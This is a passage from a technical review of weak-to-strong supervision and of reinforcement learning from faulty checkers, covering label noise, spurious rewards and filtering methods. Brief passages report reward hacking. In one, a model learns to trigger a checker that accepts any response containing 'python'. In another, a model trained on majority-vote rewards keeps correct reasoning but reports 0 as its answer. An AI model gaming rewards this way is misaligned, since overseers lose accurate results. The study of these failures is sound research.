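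Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining has narrowed the search to a subspace of dimension s. The true reward is a sum of parts, one for each of several tasks, and each part depends on one direction in that task's subspace. The supervisor knows one task well. The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely in that task's subspace, and the supervisor scores them. The main theorem is that, up to logarithmic factors,

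number of examples needed ≈ s^1.5

to find the direction with an error of about 1/√s, whatever the size d of the input.

In the paper's simulation, d is 1,024 and s is 128, so s^1.5 is about 1,450. A learner without the subspace would need on the order of d³, or a billion, examples. The formulas leave out constants, but the simulation also showed a large difference. Many of the student's neurons lined up closely with the target within 10,000 steps when it learned from the weak supervisor, but they still had not done so after 20 million steps of ordinary fine-tuning on correct scores.

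Most of that saving comes from giving the student inputs from the right subspace and transforming the scores in a way that strengthens the signal, not from tolerating wrong labels. A student trained on correct scores for the same inputs would presumably learn at least as fast. The theorem also requires the supervisor's errors to be no larger than about 1/√s (0.09 for s = 128, again ignoring constants), and it can't guarantee that the student's error will be lower than the supervisor's.

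So the student doesn't necessarily surpass its supervisor on the task it is learning. Awano and Suzuki call the student better because it keeps its other abilities, which the specialised supervisor never had. In their simulation, ordinary fine-tuning pulled neurons that served another task towards the new one, while the weak-to-strong method left them almost unchanged. The result describes how little elicitation can require when the student has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, but it doesn't explain a positive PGR.

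### Chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues published the low PGRs on chess and reward modelling before these theories appeared, so none of the theories predicted them. Wu and Sahai mention both tasks as difficult cases but model neither. Yao and colleagues tested preference data and explain why early snapshots fail, but they don't explain why preferences are harder than science questions.

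The example with the blended signal does reproduce part of the chess result. If we calculate PGR from squared errors instead of accuracies, with a perfect ceiling, it comes to

PGR = [(1 − η) − (1 − η)²] / (1 − η) = η

In this example, the share of the gap that the student recovers equals the strength of the supervisor's signal. It is near zero for very weak supervisors and rises as they improve, as it did in chess. On language classification, however, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even from very weak supervisors. The example isn't specific to any task, so explaining this difference would require showing that small models' errors overlap more with large models' features on chess than on language.

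The misfit formula doesn't apply to chess in any simple way. Larger chess students disagreed more with the smallest supervisors but were hardly more accurate. The theorem assumes fixed features and a convex set of functions, whereas Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, so this result doesn't contradict it. A student can also improve its cross-entropy without solving more puzzles, if it gives the right move a higher probability than before but still gives another move a higher one.

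In reward modelling, a small model may judge responses partly by length or politeness. The representation theory suggests that a large model trained on its labels would inherit the resulting errors, because the large model also represents those qualities clearly. Researchers could check this with existing preference data, but the published tests of the theory cover only molecules, moral judgements, reviews, and questions about science or short texts.

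Feature learning could explain, after the fact, one result about reward modelling. Awano and Suzuki point out that Burns and colleagues' extra training on the text of responses could have concentrated the student's inputs on the relevant subspace. They add that such training might also make the student more likely to lose other abilities.

Wu and Sahai prove that a student can fail by doing no better than random guessing. The failure in reward modelling looks different. Real reward-model students usually do slightly better than their supervisors, and those much larger than their supervisors get worse late in training. This looks more like students imitating their supervisors, which Wu and Sahai expect but haven't proved.

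### What can be measured on a real model

| Theory | Main quantity | What it takes to measure it | Tested use on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit | Disagreement on new examples | No true labels, but estimating the student's error also requires the supervisor's | Choosing a supervisor |
| Neighbours | Expansion, c | True labels, paraphrases and repeated training | Telling which of two labels the student would correct |
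| Representations | ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖ | Unlabelled inputs, plus a few true labels for tuning | Ranking supervisors on one task |
| Head start | Closeness to the truth before fine-tuning | True labels, for a linear probe | Comparing snapshots of one model |
| Feature learning | Subspace dimension, s | No tested method for a language model | None, synthetic data only |

The quantities that need few or no true labels are the least informative about the task. Disagreement can accompany a gain or a loss, and the representation predictor does not depend on which concept the labels stand for. Expansion and probe accuracy do depend on the concept, but measuring them requires true labels.

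Research datasets have true labels, so one could calculate the full expression P_s(I − P_w)y for SciQ, BoolQ and a preference dataset, using the same two models each time. If the inherited error were small on SciQ and large on the other two, the representation theory would explain a difference between tasks, which none of these theories has done yet.

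## Does the pattern hold when imperfect labels are used as rewards?

The pattern largely holds when a checker's verdicts are used as rewards. A model that already knows the subject well can improve even if many of the verdicts are wrong, while a model that doesn't tends to learn the errors. The details differ from ordinary fine-tuning because a reward can only strengthen answers that the model already gives.

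### How a checker's errors enter training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program decides whether each answer is right, for instance by comparing it with an answer key or by running code against tests. The experiments below mostly use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

1. The model writes several responses to the same question, often 8 or 16.
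2. The checker gives a response a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If the checker accepts 2 responses out of 8, each accepted response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If it accepts all of them or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

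A checker can accept a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language model used as the checker had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%. A wrong answer in the answer key causes both errors, since the checker then rejects right responses and accepts any that match the key.

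In ordinary fine-tuning, every wrong label trains the model towards a wrong answer, but in RLVR a wrong label does this only if the model sometimes gives that answer. Yang and colleagues call such labels active, and those the model never produces inactive. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 800 maths problems with each kind of label. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six maths benchmarks and 27.7% on three benchmarks in other subjects.

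| Wrong labels | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

When half or more of the labels were wrong but inactive, the model still gained over 11 points on maths, because inactive labels make their questions useless for training but don't teach the model anything false. When 50% or 70% of the labels were wrong and active, they did little extra harm on maths but lowered scores in other subjects by about 8 points. At 90%, active labels left the model worse than before training.

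### The threshold between learning and unlearning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a condition for when rewards from a faulty checker help. Let TPR be the share of right responses that the checker accepts and FPR the share of wrong responses that it accepts. Then

J = TPR − FPR

A right response earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so after step 3 their average advantages differ by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the chance that the model answers a question wrongly, then in the simplest case

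rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether the model gets better or worse. A checker that accepts 80% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.5, and training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect checker. One that accepts 50% of right responses and 60% of wrong ones has J = −0.1, and the model unlearns the task.

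The checker's accuracy is a poor guide to J. If the model is right 10% of the time, a checker that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its J is zero.

J equals the 1 − a − b of class-dependent noise, but RLVR makes better use of it than plain fine-tuning does. The reviewer who missed 60% of bugs and never raised a false alarm has a J of 0.4, so a model that writes programs would still improve if trained with those verdicts as rewards.

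Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to write Python while randomly flipping the checker's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
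| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. The checker with only false negatives never accepts a wrong response, so when the model is rarely right, almost all rewards are zero and σ is small. At the starting accuracy, the formula gives J/σ of about 1.6 for this checker and 0.7 for the one with only false positives, so the model should at first learn more than twice as fast from the checker with only false negatives.

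The theory also predicts that any checker with J above zero eventually brings the model to the same accuracy. The experiment stopped after two passes through the data, which was too early to test this. The prediction fails if training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as it often does. The model then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and its accuracy at that point is lower when J is lower. No checker can help with a question that the model never gets right, because there is no right response to reward.

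The formula assumes that the checker's errors are random among right responses and among wrong ones. If an error follows a rule, the model can learn to trigger it. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the same kind of trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. They conclude that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The pattern of errors also mattered more than their rate when students copied labels.

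### Wrong answers that the model already favours

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested label errors that the model was especially likely to make itself. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths, which is common in pretraining text, on science, which is less common, and on computer-generated graph puzzles, which are rare. For each model, they kept only problems it solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. For a share of these problems, they sampled 96 responses each and replaced the correct answer in the key with the model's most common wrong answer.

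With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models did about as well on new problems as they did when trained with a correct answer key. Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with up to 70% replaced. Qwen's performance on graph puzzles and Llama's on maths and science began to decline when 50% were replaced.

A rough calculation shows why it is hard to learn from a key with 70% of its answers replaced. Suppose the most common wrong answer to each question makes up 40% of a model's wrong responses, and all questions are equally hard. If that answer replaces the correct one on 30% of questions, the checker accepts 70% of right responses and 12% of wrong ones, so J averages 0.58. If it replaces the correct one on 70% of questions, the checker accepts 30% and 28%, and J averages only 0.02. J is negative on each question with a replaced answer, so the model can improve on that question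 only through what it learns from other questions. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, a model can tolerate a larger share of wrong labels when this transfer is stronger.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between models to prior exposure and to whether the written reasoning supports the answer. Part of their evidence comes from training on eight problems with correct answers. A maths-specialised Qwen model took 302 steps to come within 1% of its highest reward and gained 29.7 points of accuracy on MATH-500, while Llama took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Llama seems to have memorised the answers. When the answer key contained errors, Llama's training reward on maths was nearly the same whatever the error rate.

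Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so its results don't seem to come from trying too few approaches. Rahman and colleagues then had a language model judge whether the reasoning in each response supported the final answer. On maths, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did. This measure did not separate the models on the other tasks, because nearly all the reasoning passed on science, and Qwen and Llama scored about the same on graph puzzles. Counting only the variety among responses with supporting reasoning did match the results in all three domains, but Rahman and colleagues tried this combination after each measure had failed to match them alone.

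### Rescuing a model that failed

A causal test by Rahman and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They took the 3-billion-parameter base Llama model and further pretrained some copies on 52 billion tokens (word pieces) of maths text. They then fine-tuned every copy on 43,500 maths problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final written solutions. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning in three settings: with eight problems, with 70% of the answer key replaced, and with the model's own majority answer as the key.

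| Preparation | Eight problems | 70% wrong | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Reasoning traces | Modest gain | No gain | Modest gain |
| Maths pretraining, then solutions only | No gain | Modest gain | No gain |
| Maths pretraining, then reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

Rahman and colleagues stress that the traces are necessary, which was true for the eight problems and the majority answer. With wrong labels, the maths pretraining mattered more, since traces alone did not help and pretraining alone helped a little. This supports the idea that imperfect feedback works when the model already has the relevant knowledge. The evidence comes from changing one model's knowledge rather than comparing two model families that differ in many ways.

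But the fix depended on already having correct answers to 43,500 problems, because the researchers kept only traces that ended in a correct answer. They also tried it on only one small model and one subject.

### Is noisy data destructive?

Zhu and Kang (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter maths-specialised Qwen model on maths problems whose answer key contained only wrong answers generated by the same model. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems than with a correct key. The loss grew steadily with the error rate, from 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong to 9.8 with all of it wrong, and they found no rate below which errors were harmless.

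The paper calls the mechanism a confirmation-bias loop. The wrong answers were ones the model already tended to give, so its average reward was 149% higher than with a correct answer key, and training did little to push it toward other answers. Its answers became more uniform and its reasoning shorter. When it was allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

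Gupta and Joshi attribute such conflicting results to differences in the kind of noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on randomly chosen questions. With 40% flipped, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers followed the model's own errors, which should do more harm than random flips. That explains why their results differ from Lv and colleagues' results, but not why they differ from those of Rahman and colleagues, who also used the model's own wrong answers.

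Much of that disagreement comes from using different baselines. Rahman and colleagues say that Qwen maintains its gains, meaning it ends up well above where it started. Zhu and Kang compare their model with one trained on a correct answer key. With half the key wrong, their model scored a little over 3 points lower on MATH-500. In another experiment, correct rewards raised this model's MATH-500 score by 29 points, so it could lose 3 points and still keep most of its gain. The choice of benchmark matters too, because with the whole key wrong, the loss was larger on the hardest competition problems than on MATH-500.

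Fewer of the labels may also have been wrong in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. Zhu and Kang used stronger models and manual checks to review an existing dataset of supposedly wrong answers, and found that 16.4% were not wrong, mostly because the problem had several valid answers or the checker did not recognise an equivalent form. Rahman and colleagues relied on their own automatic checker. If the same share of their maths answers were right, a nominal 70% error rate would really be about 59%. The share could be higher, since a model's most common "wrong" answer may well be a right answer in a form the checker does not recognise, especially if the model is good at the subject. Mislabelled right answers would make Qwen look more robust on maths than it is.

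The effects of other differences are harder to judge because nobody has varied them one at a time. Rahman and colleagues got their main maths results from smaller models and trained only on problems within the model's reach. Zhu and Kang used a learning rate five times higher, which could speed up the copying of errors. The two studies are compatible with Qwen keeping most of its gain on maths at moderate error rates but losing some accuracy at every error rate.

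Zhu and Kang's other experiment is closer to human oversight. They found errors in 372 of 600 examples from a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on a corrected version, so large models did not average out these human errors.

### When the reward carries no information

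In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Matching the model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
| Matching a wrong answer from the model | 24.1 points |
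| Nothing (a coin flip for each response) | 21.4 points |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Rewards assigned by coin flip have a J of zero, so Qwen should not have improved. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiment, equally uninformative rewards added only 0.6 points. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever improved Qwen's score must have been in the model already.

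The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to clipping, a safeguard that makes training ignore changes in a word's probability beyond a set limit. With a typical limit of a fifth, a word with a probability of 1% reaches its ceiling at 1.2%, while a word at 90% can never reach its ceiling, which would be 108%. Clipping therefore restrains rare behaviour more than common behaviour, so random rewards can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This model tends to reason about maths problems in computer code, which helps it solve them.

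Others think the model had memorised the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the model was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark that could not have been in its training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers in which training activates memorised answers. But it counts every question the model starts getting right as leaked, which assumes part of what it tries to show.

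*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it finds that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. It argues that training on random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's answers are. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

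Some of the gain may not involve mathematical ability. Shao's team report on their project page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that changing only the prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement-learning papers, including the one by Shao's team. They argue that if training is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a good prompt, which requires no training.

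These results make it harder to claim that weak rewards have elicited the truth, because a higher score could come from better reasoning, a more suitable format or memorised answers. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, rewarding verified wrong answers did no better than rewarding the format, which suggests that those answers taught the model nothing useful about maths. Random rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on a newer competition. In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvement in ability.

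### When the model supplies its own rewards

Majority voting uses the model's most common answer to each question as the answer key, and it can work well even when that key is often wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This can happen because wrong answers vary. If a model answers a hard question 16 times, is wrong every time, and gives its most common answer only twice, the other 14 responses correctly receive no reward.

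This protection disappears as the model's answers converge. In another study from the review, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the model's reward kept rising. Average accuracy can hide the damage. In pooled results, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%, yet their average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose, presumably because they became more consistent on the problems they could still solve.

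Rahman and colleagues found that results depended on the model's background knowledge, as they did with wrong labels. Under majority voting, only the maths-specialised Qwen models improved on maths and science, while the others failed or collapsed. Rewarding a model for its own confidence made it collapse in every setting.

One of the failures shows that a model can keep its knowledge but stop reporting it. After 846 steps of training with majority voting on science questions, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a question about a spinning wheel, then answered 0. Since all its responses agreed, each earned the full reward.

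## Which remedies work on which tasks?

No known remedy works on every task. Burns and colleagues found that the best remedy was a loss that rewards confidence on language classification, a chain of models of increasing size on chess, and extra training on the text of the responses in reward modelling. Whether a remedy works on a task is evidence about what went wrong there. If one problem had caused all the poor results, one remedy would probably have helped everywhere. These inferences are uncertain, though, because a remedy can work for reasons its inventors didn't have in mind.

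In preliminary tests without much tuning, other remedies failed or helped only in some cases. A loss designed to tolerate wrong labels did no better than ordinary cross-entropy. Standard protections against overfitting, such as updating only a small number of parameters, brought no clear gain. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when about 60% of all labels were right, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. These results fit those with flipped labels, where a weak model's errors behaved quite differently from random noise.

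### Rewarding the student's own confidence

The confidence loss adds a second term to the usual one:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy. The student's own answer is its current prediction, rounded to 1 if the probability is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

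Using this loss is the same as training on a single blended target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

Suppose the student gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being correct, and the supervisor gives it 0.2. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.2, which would reverse its answer. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student becomes slightly less sure but keeps its answer.

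If the threshold is one half and the supervisor gives the student's answer a probability w below one half, the target moves to the student's side once α exceeds (0.5 − w)/(1 − w), which is 0.375 in this example. This value is below 0.5 unless the supervisor is completely certain, so by the end of the warm-up almost no weak label can outweigh the student's answer on the example it labels. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early in training, which is useful because students often learn the task before they learn the supervisor's errors.

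With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and using ground truth to choose when to stop training added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 under plain fine-tuning. Large students could already answer many of the questions that the labels got wrong, so imitating the supervisor seems to have been their main obstacle on these tasks.

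The loss can only reinforce what the student already predicts, which limits where it can work. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than without it. It also failed when Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer into every prompt. Average PGR was then about 0.05 instead of 0.8. The student presumably learns to repeat the supplied answer before α has risen very far, and the loss then makes it more confident in that answer.

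Another limitation is the threshold. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, so they set it to count half the examples in each batch as positive. This stops the student from giving every example the same answer and growing more confident in it. The threshold usually made little difference, but it helped a lot in a few cases. A developer looking for malicious code doesn't have balanced data. If 1% of programs are malicious, the same rule would push the student towards flagging half of all programs. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the proportion of positives from the weak labels, but a supervisor that misses most malicious programs would make that estimate too low. The rule is also impractical for tasks with many possible answers, such as writing a chess move.

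Experiments on open models have not reproduced the large gain. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) reports that a version of the loss left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by about a point, and EleutherAI found only weak evidence that its version helped. Both groups used students with 8 billion parameters. Their results are compatible with the original one, where the loss helped mainly when the gap between supervisor and student was very large, but the 80% figure still comes from only one family of models.

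### Going through intermediate models

Bootstrapping replaces one large step in model size with several small ones. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for a larger one still. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate sizes. On chess, with 50,000 new puzzles for each step, this raised PGR, especially for the largest students. It gave only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

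Their explanation is that chess students recovered a large share of a small gap but almost none of a large one, so several small steps should work better than one large step. On the other tasks, PGR stayed level or rose as the gap widened. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this explanation can account for. Each row assumes three small steps with evenly spaced ceilings and the same PGR at each.

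| Pattern | Supervisor | Final ceiling | PGR, one leap | PGR, each small step | Student after one leap | Student after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like chess | 20% | 80% | 5% | 40% | 23% | 56% |
| Like language tasks | 60% | 90% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 73% |
| Like reward modelling | 60% | 72% | 10% | 10% | 61% | 62% |

The first row matches the experiments. In the second, the student ends slightly lower after three steps than after one leap, whereas Burns and colleagues saw small improvements on language tasks. This shortfall depends on the invented numbers, since a PGR of 35% at each small step would bring the student to 77%. In the third row, bootstrapping should help a little, because the student recovers a tenth of the remaining gap three times instead of once. Burns and colleagues saw no improvement, though they might have missed a one-point gain in a preliminary test.

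The small steps in reward modelling may also recover less than the calculation assumes. Researchers measured PGR with supervisors trained on ground truth, but in a chain the second supervisor is trained on the first one's labels. If the first scores long responses too highly, the second may learn the same bias and pass it on, and nothing in the later labels would correct it. Bootstrapping would then help when a supervisor's labels contain too little signal for a much stronger student, as seems likely for a very weak chess player, and fail when the errors are systematic and easy to learn. Nobody has tested this by tracing particular errors along a chain.

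### Training only on easy examples

People can often label easy examples correctly even when they can't label hard ones. Training only on the easy examples avoids the supervisor's errors, so it tests whether those errors were the problem.

The most encouraging results come from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They tested models on hard questions after giving them either easy or hard examples with correct labels, and calculated the supervision gap recovered:

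SGR = (accuracy after easy examples − untrained accuracy) / (accuracy after hard examples − untrained accuracy)

The gap here is measured from the untrained student, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor. Llama-2-70B usually recovered 70% to 100% of this gap on school science, college science, trivia and school maths. Ten examples in the prompt were enough for the science questions. With trivially simple examples in the right format, accuracy varied with the examples' difficulty, so the model was not just learning how to lay out an answer. The researchers think that easy examples elicit knowledge in a way that hardly depends on difficulty, perhaps by getting the model to answer according to what it represents as true.

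A very large difference in difficulty reduced the benefit. For college science questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples (age 13 to 14) and 57% with third-grade examples (age 8 to 9). Even so, easy examples gave better results on college questions than hard ones did when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less optimistic conclusion. They ranked questions from six datasets by how thousands of language models had answered them, using the Rasch model from educational testing:

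P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The researchers used the formula to estimate every question's difficulty and every model's ability together. They then split each dataset into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Fine-tuning helped most at neighbouring levels, and accuracy at distant levels could fall below what it was before fine-tuning.

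The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because the questions people find hard are often not the ones models find hard. In most of the datasets, human measures such as school grade had little or no correlation with the model-based ranking. A set of questions that people find easy therefore probably includes many that models find hard, and it may cover most of the range of model difficulty that Kordi and colleagues deliberately separated. That would be good news for oversight, since people label the questions they find easy. Kordi and colleagues also used models that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Hase and colleagues' main results come from a base model. Much of the elicitation had probably already happened in the instruction-following models, so fine-tuning could improve them less and damage them more.

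Chess is a clearer failure. Burns and colleagues trained models on puzzles rated below various cutoffs between 800 and 1300, with correct moves as labels. The models often improved on somewhat harder puzzles, rated up to 1500 or higher, but on puzzles rated 2000 and above they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. The ratings came from human players, so the difference between human and model difficulty doesn't obviously explain the failure.

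Correct labels on easy puzzles were not enough, so the supervisor's errors can't be the whole problem in chess. The model may lack the skill that hard puzzles need, or easy puzzles may reward a shortcut that fails on hard ones, such as looking for an immediate check. The same model solved more puzzles when trained on correct labels for puzzles of every difficulty, which suggests that chess training teaches the model some new skill as well as eliciting what it already knows. Science questions differ from chess puzzles in that the aim is to answer truthfully at every school grade.

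Results in reinforcement learning are mixed on whether leaving out hard problems helps. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.0% of the second-hardest group of maths problems after training on the three easiest groups, and 24.9% after training on all five. Training on an equal number of randomly selected problems did even worse, so the shorter training doesn't explain the gain. A small model may learn little from hard problems because it rarely produces a right answer to reward. But Kordi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pikus and colleagues in which training on the hardest examples did best. Whether a problem is too hard presumably depends on how often the model solves it.

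### Spending a labelling budget

Developers can often buy some good labels, but not many. Mallen and Belrose asked how to divide a fixed budget between good labels at $1 each and weak labels at $0.10 each. The dollars are notional, with $1 defined as the price of one good label. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters produced the weak labels. The student, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on those first and then on the good labels.

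They found that the best choice of labels depends on the budget. With a small budget, the developer should buy only weak labels, because it would cover too few good ones to learn from. With a large budget, good labels alone are best. With a budget in between, a mixture works better than either kind alone. The table shows the best divisions they found, averaged over several language datasets. I calculated the label counts from the reported proportions, so the counts are approximate.

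| Budget | Weak labels | Good labels | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| $257 | 1,220 | 135 | 77% |
| $1,025 | 420 | 980 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0 | 4,100 | 87% |

For the $257 budget, the best mixture was about 90% weak labels. At $0.10 per weak label and $1 per good one, that budget buys about 1,220 weak labels for $122 and 135 good ones for $135.

Mixing weak and good labels helps in the middle regime because weak labels stop being useful before the budget is spent. The first weak labels show the student roughly what the task is. Later ones mostly repeat what it has already learned, including errors, and a few good labels can correct some of those errors. When the weak labels came from a larger and better supervisor, there were fewer errors to correct, so mixing had less of an advantage.

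Mallen and Belrose also put two labelled examples in every prompt during fine-tuning. This raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of $65, and from 82% to 84% at $1,025. It hardly mattered whether those two examples had weak or good labels, although the quality of the labels used for fine-tuning mattered a lot. The researchers think the examples make the task more salient, which would explain why even poorly labelled ones help. Using the good labels on the examples where the student was least certain gave 79% accuracy instead of 77% at $257, which is within the margin of error.

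Larger students needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 256 to 1,024 good labels drew out most of what a 70-billion-parameter Llama model knew, but did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter one. This would be expected if the labels elicit knowledge that the larger model holds in a more accessible form. Mallen and Belrose tested only binary text classification, on tasks for which good labels can be bought.

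### Discarding labels that are probably wrong

*Trust Functions* tries to identify the supervisor's errors before the student sees them. The method has four steps:

1. Have the supervisor answer questions from a dataset with known answers, and record its last-layer activations at the end of each answer.
2. Train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict from those activations whether the answer is right.
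3. Have the supervisor label the new questions, and score every label with the trust function.
4. Train the student on the labels with the highest scores.

The known answers can come from a different dataset, as long as the questions have the same format. For the tests of world knowledge, the researchers trained the trust function on MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets. Of the labels it selected on those datasets, 98% were right.

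The paper reports "recovery", which is the student's improvement over its untrained state as a share of the improvement it gets from ground-truth training. Recovery can be very different from PGR. In the next table, an OLMo2 model with 1 billion parameters supervises one with 7 billion, and the PGR column is calculated from the reported accuracies.

| | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
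| Supervisor | 43.1% | 0% | |
| Student before training | 65.1% | 72% | 0% |
| Student trained on randomly selected weak labels | 69.3% | 85% | 48% |
| Student trained on trusted weak labels | 73.7% | almost 100% | 99% |
| Student trained on the same number of true labels | 73.8% | 100% | 100% |

The student had a PGR of 72% before it saw any weak labels, so its PGR of 85% after training on plain weak labels overstates how much they helped. Measured by recovery, plain weak labels gave only about half of the improvement that true labels would have given, and filtering gave nearly all of it.

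The maths results were also good. The supervisor solved only 4.3% of the competition problems in the test. A Qwen student with 4 billion parameters went from 10.9% before training to 19.6% with unfiltered labels, 22.0% with trusted ones and 22.9% with true ones. (These students learned by reinforcement learning, with the supervisor's answers as the answer key.)

On chess, some students trained on trusted labels did better than students trained on true ones. A Qwen student with 14 billion parameters solved 38.1% of puzzles with unfiltered labels, 44.1% with trusted labels and 39.9% with true labels. However, the true labels belonged to randomly chosen puzzles. When the student was trained on the trusted puzzles with true labels, it solved 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The trusted puzzles were easier on average, but training on equally easy puzzles chosen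 without the trust function gave only 35.9%. It isn't clear what else made the trusted puzzles better for training.

Some of the supervisor's apparent errors were not errors. A chess engine often rated the "wrong" moves above the official ones, and two thirds of them led to a forced checkmate. However, not every student caught up. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student reached 41.5% on trusted labels and 54.5% on true ones.

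Filtering also made bootstrapping more effective. A chain of Qwen models ending at 14 billion parameters reached 39.1% with unfiltered labels, only a point above direct training. With filtering at each step, it reached 48.2%, four points above direct training on trusted labels. This fits the idea that the errors passed along a chain limit its performance.

A developer who wants to keep the share of wrong labels below some limit can check a small labelled sample from the new task. If n labels in the sample score above a cutoff and a share r of them is wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share is no higher than

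r + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.04, so the developer would need to see at most 6% wrong to be confident of staying under 10%. In the paper's example, a limit of 10% left 16% of the labels usable. Trying many cutoffs on the same sample weakens the guarantee.

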